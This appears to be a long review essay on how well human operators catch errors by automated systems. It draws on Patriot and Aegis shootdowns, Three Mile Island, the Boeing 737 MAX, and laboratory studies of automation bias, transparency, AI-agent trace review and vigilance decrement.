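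In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vigilance alone was not enough for the crew that shot down the Tornado, who were watching the display, saw the track and queried it. They lacked a reason to doubt the classification, although the Army had test results that would have given them one.

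### Reforms, and the same errors in later tests

In the first reform, after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of combat. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still controlled permission to fire in 2017.

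Other changes took longer. The Army accepted that Patriot is not always right and added oversight of firing decisions. It also put incidents like those of 2003 into training, where operators now learn to query the system about its classifications. Two people in a van had previously run engagements, but the Army developed a coordination centre for battalion headquarters, similar in concept to the combat information centres on Navy cruisers. Hawley's team also proposed longer and more demanding training, but the Army mostly added new material to old courses.

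In 2006, the Army tested new software together with the coordination centre. Hawley reports that mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their training events without reaching the performance goals, and planners rewrote parts of the test to allow for this. The results therefore don't distinguish faults in Patriot from the effects of poor preparation. After a test that ended in January 2013, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", as in the two preceding tests. Before this test, the unit had lost many of its experienced operators to other units. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

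Hawley attributes the repetition partly to bureaucracy. When a test reveals a hardware or software fault, Army rules require the programme manager to produce a plan to correct it, and an evaluator tracks progress. If the fault is in training, the evaluator can inform the commands responsible but cannot require a plan from them. A software weakness that the Army decides to leave to the operators can therefore go untracked and uncorrected.

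These tests have one advantage over accident reports because the testers know which tracks are friendly. But Hawley and DOT&E don't report how many friendly tracks the crews encountered, so an error rate can't be calculated from their findings.

### The Navy's practice with Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army uses Patriot with how the US Navy uses its Aegis air defence system, which has nearly the same automatic functions. Both systems can label a track as friendly, unknown or hostile, and have a setting in which they fire unless a person intervenes. In the Navy, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. They can also turn on automatic queries, labelling and removal of false tracks separately, whereas Patriot's automatic mode, Hawley complains, is mostly all or nothing. A 1991 Navy training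 manual warns sailors that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning.

Under the manual, they must then assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct reply. A Navy crew following that advice could have shot down the Tornado too. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. They attribute the error to a bias against automation, but the stress of the battle explains it at least as well.

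In December 2024, a month after their comparison appeared, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistakenly shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, according to US Central Command. Both aviators survived. Accidents are too few to rank the two services' approaches, and there is no count of how many tracks each service's crews judged correctly.

### Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in 1979, operators overrode an automatic system that was responding correctly. A routine fault had shut down the reactor, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light went out, and operators thought the valve had closed, but this meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and operators had no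 ready way to tell which ones were important.

At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically. The operators misread a high water level in one vessel as a sign that the whole system was too full, and they cut back the flow. The presidential commission, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the damage would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps running. It also described a similar valve failure at another plant in 1977, after which nobody had passed on a clear warning. Hawley found no mention of Three Mile Island or the Vincennes in the Army's assessments of how well Patriot suited its operators, although specialists had widely discussed both accidents.

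The crew of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, did not know about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which put their aircraft into a dive. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail, and on this flight it was using data from a faulty sensor. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, use official reports to reconstruct what the pilots faced. Pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser's motor if the autopilot was pushing the nose down by mistake, but not if MCAS was, because MCAS disabled the cut-off switch. A pilot who could not tell which system was acting could not predict whether pulling back would stop the motor.

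The captain did not have an accurate model of MCAS, but he kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations by using a thumb switch to correct the stabiliser. He never mentioned these corrections to the first officer, who therefore lacked the information he needed to continue them when he took over control. The first officer did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Knowing about MCAS was also not enough to prevent a crash. The crew of the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX that crashed in March 2019 had supposedly learned about the function and how to disable it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by US investigators, who found that the pilots' responses did not match what Boeing had assumed when it classified the hazard. Patriot's operators had inherited a similar untested assumption.

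### The overrides that nobody investigated

None of these investigations could establish how often similar crews had correctly rejected a wrong classification. Patriot crews probably had many opportunities to do so. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery in 2003. He described tracks for missiles that did not exist and US aircraft that Patriot had identified as incoming missiles. The Register (2004) printed an account in which a technical representative from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in on a crew and shouted "Don't shoot!"

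If crews met four such tracks during the war and fired on two, they rejected half of the wrong classifications; if they met two hundred and fired on two, they rejected 99%. Either way, investigators would have had the same two accidents to explain and could have written much the same reports. Some of the factors they identified, such as poor communications or missing IFF codes, may also have been present at batteries that made no mistake.

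Investigators can reach different explanations of the same accident. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to its transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules themselves among the causes. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the official explanation for the F/A-18 shootdown centred on operators at two batteries. Hawley focused on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

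Hawley may also be subject to hindsight bias, since the accidents seemed to prove him right. He concedes that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make but not their timing or number, and a warning that something will eventually go wrong is hard to refute. But his account has stronger support than an explanation written afterwards would have, because he warned specifically about the automatic mode eleven years before the accidents, and later tests produced the same errors.

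### Hawley's doubt about supervision

Hawley has become less optimistic about what training can achieve. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such a system. The job requires sustained vigilance and situation awareness, and he thinks people are very poor at both. He considers reliable supervision of a complex automated system to be, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". He still supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators, as long as crews have learned from experience when to trust the system.

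The errors Patriot crews made in these accidents and tests are poor evidence that training would fail, because the crews had not received the preparation Hawley recommends. By his account, the Army did not substantially lengthen its courses after 2003, and it moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

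## Laboratory and simulator experiments on catching wrong advice

Experiments can measure how often people reject wrong advice, which the Patriot investigations did not. In most of them, people learn a task and work for a while with an aid that is nearly always right, and then the aid fails. Researchers record whether people notice the failure, what evidence they look at before accepting the advice, and how well they do the work by hand once the aid stops.

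### Divided attention and taking over

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people work through four half-hour sessions on a simplified flight simulator. In one experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with most faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. People in the constant condition caught about a third of the faults the system missed, compared with about four-fifths in the alternating condition. This difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In a separate experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the faults the system missed efficiently whether or not its reliability varied.

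People could evidently recognise a fault when they looked at the gauges. Those with a steady system had stopped looking often enough to catch faults, because steering and managing the fuel required their attention more often than the gauges did. It is uncertain whether this was complacency, because the experimenters did not work out how often it was best to check.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) studied what happens when people have to take over from automation. People are *out of the loop* when they no longer follow a process closely enough to step in. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. After the failure, they took longer to decide than they had before using the system, and slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness. According to *Human Performance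 Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the loss was greatest in the group whose system carried out its own proposal once the person consented. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to a shift from working out decisions to passively receiving them.

### Looking at the evidence and missing it

Manzey and colleagues ran experiments on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. In the first, 56 engineering students spent a four-and-a-half-hour session learning to diagnose faults such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, and all of them passed a test on the procedures. The next session had five 40-minute blocks. One group of 14 worked by hand throughout, and three other groups of 14 each had a different version of an aid for the middle three blocks. One version only named the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the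 most automated version carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

Students could always get the evidence they needed to check a diagnosis, but they had to click to see it. Clicking on a tank level or flow reading displayed it for ten seconds, so the clicks recorded which readings each student had looked at. Checking a diagnosis took two to four readings. For the hardest faults, the student also had to intervene in the system and watch the result.

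The diagnostic aid was right 18 times in a row, and students using it diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91% for the group working by hand. When the aid then misdiagnosed a fault, 18 of the 42 students using it followed its advice. The fault was not hard, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

Seven of those 18 students had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had in earlier blocks, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some students kept up the routine of checking without taking in what they saw, a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The time spent on a reading is only indirect evidence for this, because a student might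 have noticed the conflict quickly and decided to trust the aid anyway.

Manzey and colleagues designed a second experiment to separate these explanations, with 88 students who all used the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the readings had shown. Among students who accepted the diagnosis after opening the right readings, those who couldn't report the readings hadn't taken them in, while those who could report the contradiction had discounted it. The researchers conclude that commission errors can arise in either way, as well as from incomplete checking. A log showing that a reviewer opened every relevant screen is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked the advice.

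The second experiment also varied the students' experience of the aid. The aid gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical failure, and half the students had already seen it fail at the start. A failure had a stronger effect than a run of correct diagnoses, which is one reason to let people experience failures during training.

In the first experiment, similar numbers of students followed the wrong diagnosis with each version of the aid: six of 14 when it only named the fault, seven of 14 when it also listed actions, and five of 14 when it carried them out. With groups this small and one wrong diagnosis per student, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between versions. Even the combined result, 18 of 42, is compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 58%. In earlier studies with a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong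 diagnosis.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

The version of the aid mattered more after the researchers removed the aid. In the last block, students who had carried out the actions themselves controlled the oxygen level better than in the first block, while those whose aid had carried out the actions for them did slightly worse. All three groups still diagnosed faults as accurately as before, and faster. They had all practised diagnosis throughout, if only by checking the aid, but the students with the most automated version had not practised control.

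A meta-analysis published in 2014 looked for a general pattern in 18 experiments, including this one and the one by Endsley and Kiris. For each experiment, it ranked the conditions from less to more automated, ranked the results, and calculated *Kendall's tau*, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

| Outcome | Experiments that measured it | Average tau with more automation |
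|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it stops | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped routine work but hurt recovery from automation failures. The researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. They ranked results only by whether differences were statistically significant, since few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the averages show a direction but not how much performance people lose.

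The authors also proposed that the damage is greatest when a system moves from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that included this change, they calculated a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure is less solid than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and both came from Manzey's laboratory. One was the life-support experiment, in which students improved their control of the oxygen both when the aid only named the fault and when it also recommended what to do. The loss appeared only when the aid also took the action itself.

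Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the trade-off holds in complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who weren't students. In those four, routine performance was better with more automation in one, worse in another, and not reliably different in the other two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured recovery, and it found no effect.

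The researchers also ran their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators handled complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. They compared four levels of automation of the operating procedures. Routine performance and workload did not differ reliably between the levels. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of the meta-analysis's result.

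Jamieson and Skraaning also object to any ranking of systems by degree of automation. Pilots select the functions of an airliner's autoflight system in many combinations, which have no single order from least to most automated. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had given pilots a fixed hierarchy of automation levels but dropped it after using it in operation. At a workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose group had spent five or six meetings on such scales asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody did.

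Wickens and colleagues (2020), some of whom worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation. They criticised the nuclear experiment's choice of automation and its measure of situation awareness, and suggested that it may have had too little statistical power. The results that Jamieson and Skraaning tabulate also include nothing on manual performance after the automation stops. Their experiment is good evidence against the claim that more automation always reduces situation awareness, but the claim about failures remains untested in that setting. The meta-analysis found no sign that experts differed from students, but it included so few expert samples that it was unlikely to detect a difference.

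It is also unclear why some people recover better than others. Griffiths and colleagues had found that among people who already trusted a highly automated aid a good deal, each extra point of trust slowed the response by almost ten seconds. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports no such effect of trust and no effect of fatigue. With high automation, people who were more engaged in the task took over faster, and people with a heavier workload were less accurate. The workload result fits badly with the common explanation that automation harms recovery by leaving people too little to do.

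Most of this dispute concerns taking over after a breakdown, which differs from overriding wrong advice. The best evidence on overriding comes from an experiment with airline pilots by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Manzey and colleagues describe. The pilots had to deal with ice on either the wing or the tail. One aid indicated where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft that the advice didn't fit, and the aid that recommended a response did more harm. For advice, at least, this experiment with professionals in a realistic simulator gives some support to the idea that recommending an action is riskier than describing a situation.

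### Telling people how an aid decides

One way to try to give reviewers a mental model is *transparency*, which in this research means information that helps people understand what a system is doing and why. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and also made people depend more on automation. They then tested two forms of transparency.

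In the researchers' first experiment, 72 psychology students steered a ship on a screen to avoid another one. The students had learned a rule of the road requiring them to pass behind the other ship, which usually meant turning right. An aid recommended which way to turn, and its advice was correct in 28 of the 32 trials that needed a turn. The researchers told the students beforehand that the aid weighed safety, efficiency and the rules of the road. Students in an earlier experiment had often rejected advice to turn left from a similar aid that did not consider the rules.

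Students who knew that the aid had considered the rules followed 61% of its correct advice to turn left, up from 48% in the earlier experiment. They followed 68% of its wrong advice, down from 85%. Both differences were in the desired direction, but the comparison is weak because the aid had changed along with the explanation and the two groups of students were in different experiments. In another passage, Pharmer and colleagues give the earlier figure for correct left-turn advice as 63%, which would mean there was no gain.

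In the second experiment, which had a proper control group, 56 students did the same task with an aid that was wrong in 8 of 32 trials. Half of them also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation, which ranged from 65% to 80%. The confidence figure was informative, because the aid was never wrong when it was 75% or above and was wrong in 5 of 12 trials when it was below 70%.

| | Confidence shown | Confidence not shown |
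|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Correct advice followed | 76.2% | 74.5% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. For the first row, the published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of about 8 points to an increase of about 26 points in how often participants followed wrong advice. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out substantial harm.

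The confidence figure may have been little use because it was lowest in the trials where the two directions were hardest to tell apart, which were difficult for the students too. The same can happen when a reviewer and an aid rely on the same failing sensor. Even in the least confident trials the aid was right 7 times in 12, so students gained by overruling it only if they judged those trials better than it did. The displayed confidence also varied less than the aid's actual accuracy, which ranged from 58% on hard problems to 100% on easy ones. And students already followed the aid less often on hard problems (64%) than on easy ones (81%).

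Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, gave a fuller explanation and got a worse result. They asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to write a job application letter in 20 minutes. An assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text, and the researchers put a spelling or grammar error in two of every five suggestions. Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions, how the program filters them and how the writer's text shapes them.

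Participants who saw the longer video knew more about how the assistant worked. But their letters needed about two-thirds of a standard deviation more corrections per word, according to an automatic grammar checker. In a further exploratory analysis, the researchers found that they had also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Two of the researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone and found no difference between the groups.

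Rismani and colleagues suggest that a sense of understanding may have led to too much trust. Participants who saw the longer video rated the assistant as easier to use, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of ratings they tested. Language background could also explain the result, since two-thirds of those who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the long one. The researchers found no sign that this affected which suggestions people accepted, but a sample of 48 could easily be too small to show an effect. An eight-person pilot had the opposite result, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted after the fuller explanation and 22% of those accepted after the short one. The safest reading is that the fuller explanation did not help.

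There was little reason to expect a lesson on how the assistant works to help participants reject its wrong suggestions. Anyone fluent in English can reject a misspelt sentence without knowing how a language model works. All the participants noticed that some suggestions contained errors. They needed to read each suggestion carefully, and the lesson gave them no more time to do that.

### Reviewing the record of an agent's work

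Errors in a web-browsing agent's answer are harder to spot than a misspelling. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, an agent that searches websites and records its steps in a *trace*, with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

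In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed this, but none of them then got the right answer. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive.

The researchers then tested three summaries of the trace. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain the gap. Several participants who accepted wrong answers wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. But an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still misread a price, and the flowchart showed the plan more clearly than it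 showed how the agent read the price.

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each item had links to the relevant part of the trace and a mark showing whether the agent had met it, contradicted it or left it unknown. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong. They could also search the web. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new display, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful gain. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages and average ratings.

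| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found the same number of errors with both displays. The new display's entire gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected when using the ordinary trace. They found errors faster with the new display, but with so few participants, the interval around that difference includes zero. The rise in their confidence when they were wrong is also uncertain, but it is worrying because people who feel surer of an answer have less reason to check it again.

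Part of the explanation may be that the researchers wrote the display's annotations by hand, following the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. The ticks therefore gave participants no evidence independent of the agent's claims. One participant remarked that they could check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

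### From information on the screen to a usable model

A reviewer with a usable mental model of a system can name the kind of case in which its advice is likely to be wrong and knows what evidence would expose the error. Information on a screen becomes part of that model only if it changes what the reviewer expects the system to do. These experiments gave most participants information but left them to build such a model themselves.

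The life-support students understood the plant well, but all they knew about the aid was that it was good though imperfect. That warning applied equally to every diagnosis, so it gave them no reason to check the nineteenth more closely than the eighteenth. If they had known that the aid tended to confuse two particular faults, they would have known which reading to study. The long video about the writing assistant covered its inputs and how it produced text, but not its blind spots. The ship aid's confidence figure singled out risky cases, much as the status flag did in the earlier worked example, but it didn't give the student better evidence to consult.

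The list of assumptions in the agent display comes closest to a usable model. For example, "The youth price is an estimate" identifies a weak point that a reviewer can check in a minute on the aquarium's website. Participants valued these lists, and some used them to find errors. Two were suspicious of short or empty lists, since an agent can make an assumption without recording it.

None of these experiments directly tested participants' mental models of the aid. A researcher could do so by asking people to predict which cases the aid will get wrong, then checking whether those who predict well reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. Rismani and colleagues did measure understanding, but with questions about how the assistant worked. Their result is evidence against teaching people about mechanisms in general, but we can learn little from it about the value of teaching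 them where a system fails.

### Students, short sessions and frequent failures

Planted errors were common in most of these experiments. The life-support aid gave only one wrong diagnosis in 19, but the ship aid was wrong in one turn in eight in the first experiment and one in four in the second. Two in five of the writing assistant's suggestions contained an error, and half of the agent's answers in the last trace study were wrong. People have good reason to stay suspicious when errors are that frequent. They may check an aid much less carefully after it has been right for months, so laboratory catch rates could be higher than those in real use.

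Researchers use frequent errors because studying rare ones takes many participants, as each person can meet a first failure only once. Suppose a better display would reduce the share of people who follow a first wrong diagnosis from 43% to 30%. An experiment would need about 210 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance threshold. Manzey and colleagues had 14 per group, and each participant spent nine hours on the study.

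Other features of the laboratory could make catch rates lower than they would be in real work. The ship students took part online for course credit, in sessions of about 45 minutes, and had little to lose by following bad advice. An experienced nurse or analyst has more knowledge of the work to check a recommendation against. But the pilots in the icing experiment also had such knowledge, and wrong advice still misled them.

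These biases distort the rate in opposite directions, so the 43% from the life-support experiment is not an estimate of how often people follow wrong advice at work. Comparisons within an experiment are more dependable. The students who followed the wrong diagnosis had the same training as the 14 who worked without an aid, only one of whom got that fault wrong.

The instructions may matter as much as the sample. Researchers told the life-support students to check every diagnosis, and asked participants in the trace studies to decide whether each answer was correct. At work, reviewers usually have other tasks to finish. Several participants in the trace studies said they would put less effort into checking in everyday use, and one admitted being able to "shut [their] brain off when using these systems".

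## Experiments on long watches, false alarms and repeated approvals

Most of the experiments in the previous section had short sessions and frequent errors. At work, a reviewer may watch a display for hours before anything goes wrong, or approve fifty harmless requests before a dangerous one arrives. Psychologists have studied long watches since the 1940s, but experiments on people who approve AI agents' actions are much more recent.

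A reviewer may let an error through because they did not take in the evidence, because they had doubts but did not object, or because they did not understand the system well enough to know what to look for. These experiments mostly measured attention or willingness to object. None tested whether participants could tell where the system was likely to fail, although some asked how well they felt they understood it.

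### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British radar observers searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he built a simulated radar display known as the clock test. A pointer moved around a dial in single steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Observers watched it for two hours and had to report each double step.

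According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written with tank crews in mind, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. In later experiments with many different tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that telling Patriot crews to try harder would not have kept them as vigilant as their general wanted.

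The observers in the clock test had no automated system to understand, and they knew exactly what counted as a signal. But a missed signal could mean that an observer had not seen the double step, or had seen something but was not sure enough to report it.

### Poorer discrimination or greater reluctance

*Signal detection theory* separates these possibilities. It assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence for a signal. Real signals give more evidence on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the observer needs a cut-off, called the *criterion*, and reports anything above it. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the observer can tell signals from other events. It is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in both cases, then

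d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of signals the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other events the observer wrongly reports as signals. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

In this invented example, an observer's hit rate falls from 80% to 70% for three different reasons.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculated d′ |
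|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5.0% | 2.49 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 70% | 2.5% | 2.49 |
| Later, with poorer discrimination | 70% | 5.0% | 2.17 |
| Later, with attention elsewhere an eighth of the time | 70% | 4.4% | 2.23 |

Counting only missed signals would not distinguish these cases. Even with the false alarms, the last row is easy to misread, because an observer who sometimes looks away seems to have become both less sensitive and more cautious. Each problem calls for a different remedy. A clearer display may help an observer who has trouble telling signals from non-signals, and a break may help one whose attention has drifted. An observer who has become reluctant to report may need assurance that a mistaken report will not harm them.

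Researchers have disagreed about why detection declines during long watches since 1963, when two of the first experiments to use signal detection theory reached opposite conclusions. *The vigilance decrement* quotes a 1977 survey which found that observers consistently adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, that this explained at least part of nearly every decline, and that sensitivity did not usually fall. Another analysis from that period found that sensitivity fell only when events came no more than about 2.5 seconds apart and observers had to compare each one with a remembered standard. But a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority.

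Thomson and colleagues challenged that finding in 2016. In an easy task, observers make so few false alarms that the false-alarm rate can hardly fall. A stricter criterion therefore mainly lowers the hit rate, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Thomson's team asked people to watch a series of words and report any that named a four-legged animal. One group also saw names of creatures without four legs, which prompted false alarms. The researchers compared responses to those words with responses to the real targets and found a stricter criterion but no loss of sensitivity. A 2021 experiment that used a different method found evidence of all three changes in the table. When other researchers applied that method to a larger set of data, they found lapses of attention instead of a loss of sensitivity.

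The evidence that people grow more reluctant to report a signal is therefore stronger than the evidence that they become unable to tell it from background. For someone supervising automation, the signal is the system's mistake, and a stricter criterion means they need more evidence before they object.

### When real cases are rare

Reluctance is partly reasonable when real cases are rare. Suppose one case in 1,000 is real, and an automated detector flags 99% of real cases and 1% of the others. In 100,000 cases, it correctly flags 99 of the 100 real ones and wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are real. Detecting every real case would add just one correct alert. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help far more, because about half of the alerts would then be real.

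A reviewer who dismisses every one of the original alerts is right 91% of the time but misses every real case. Investigating them all is still worthwhile if an investigation establishes whether the alert is real and missing a real case is more than about 11 times as bad as having to investigate an alert. But a reviewer who sees one false alert after another is seldom reminded of the harm a missed case can do.

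*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled images and the share containing a target varied. As targets became more common, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms, as would be expected if they needed less evidence to report one. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one, and reported a target in more than half of the images without one when 90% did.

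A queue in which 9% of alerts are real is close to the 10% condition. If reviewers missed half of the real alerts in such a queue, they would act on only about 50 of every 100 real cases, even if the detector found 99. The comparison is loose, since an experienced analyst with access to logs has more information than someone labelling images. Field studies can measure how many alerts real teams receive and how many they dismiss.

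Combining the judgments of up to seven labellers usually reduced errors, but not misses at 10% or false alarms at 90%, where most individuals made the same mistake. If seven people each independently miss 55% of targets, a majority vote misses 61%, whereas it misses 29% if each person misses 40%. A second reviewer who has worked through the same queue of mostly false alerts may therefore add less protection than a manager expects.

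The rarity of signals may also explain part of the decline in Mackworth's test. On one account, observers at first expect more signals than there are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. *The vigilance decrement* describes an analysis of 30 published studies that supported this account. In several experiments, people who had first trained with frequent signals also detected more in later sessions than people who had trained with rare ones, regardless of how common signals were in those sessions. These experiments are mainly about willingness to report, and participants had no reason to learn how a detector worked.

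### Depleted attention, underload and mind wandering

Expectation does not explain why a phone call should restore performance. One long-standing theory is that watching for signals uses up a limited supply of mental resources, so performance should decline faster on harder tasks. A rival theory is that performance declines because the work is too dull to hold attention (*underload*), in which case people should do better on more demanding tasks.

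Experiments on monitoring several sources at once have had mixed results. In one, people who had to monitor three displays began to miss more signals almost immediately. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in detection, although their detection was far from perfect throughout.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested how people respond to a single automation failure. Participants worked for 30 minutes in one of three groups. The first did a simple visual vigilance task. The second watched the engine gauges in a flight simulation while automation dealt with any faults, and the third also had to steer and manage fuel. In the first and third groups, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The second group, which only watched the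 gauges, caught it equally well in both periods.

Neither theory predicts this pattern on its own. Boredom could explain the decline in the simple task, while competing work is a more likely cause in the group with three jobs. Watching a fairly complex display with no other tasks may have been demanding enough to hold people's attention without exhausting it. The result also agrees with the earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently. That experiment included repeated failures, so the later one adds evidence that competing tasks also make people more likely to miss a single failure. Molloy and Parasuraman measured whether people noticed the failure, which depends mostly on attention. Each participant had only one failure to detect, so each person's result was either a detection or a miss.

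*Mind wandering* is thinking about something other than the task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), a research review, gives estimates that it takes up 24% to 60% of people's time. The review describes a simulator study in which pilots with more automation and nothing to do tended to think about unrelated matters rather than the flight ahead. It also cites experiments in which people understood less of a text when their minds wandered. An operator who misses a few changes on a display may likewise misunderstand the situation, find later readings harder to follow and become more distracted. That would damage situation awareness even in someone who knew the automation well.

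*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested whether people's minds wander more when automation is reliable. Sixteen people supervised an autopilot as it steered an unmanned aircraft around obstacles, in two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 27 of 67 manoeuvres in one session and 5 of 67 in the other. About every two minutes, a question on a second screen asked what the person had been thinking about.

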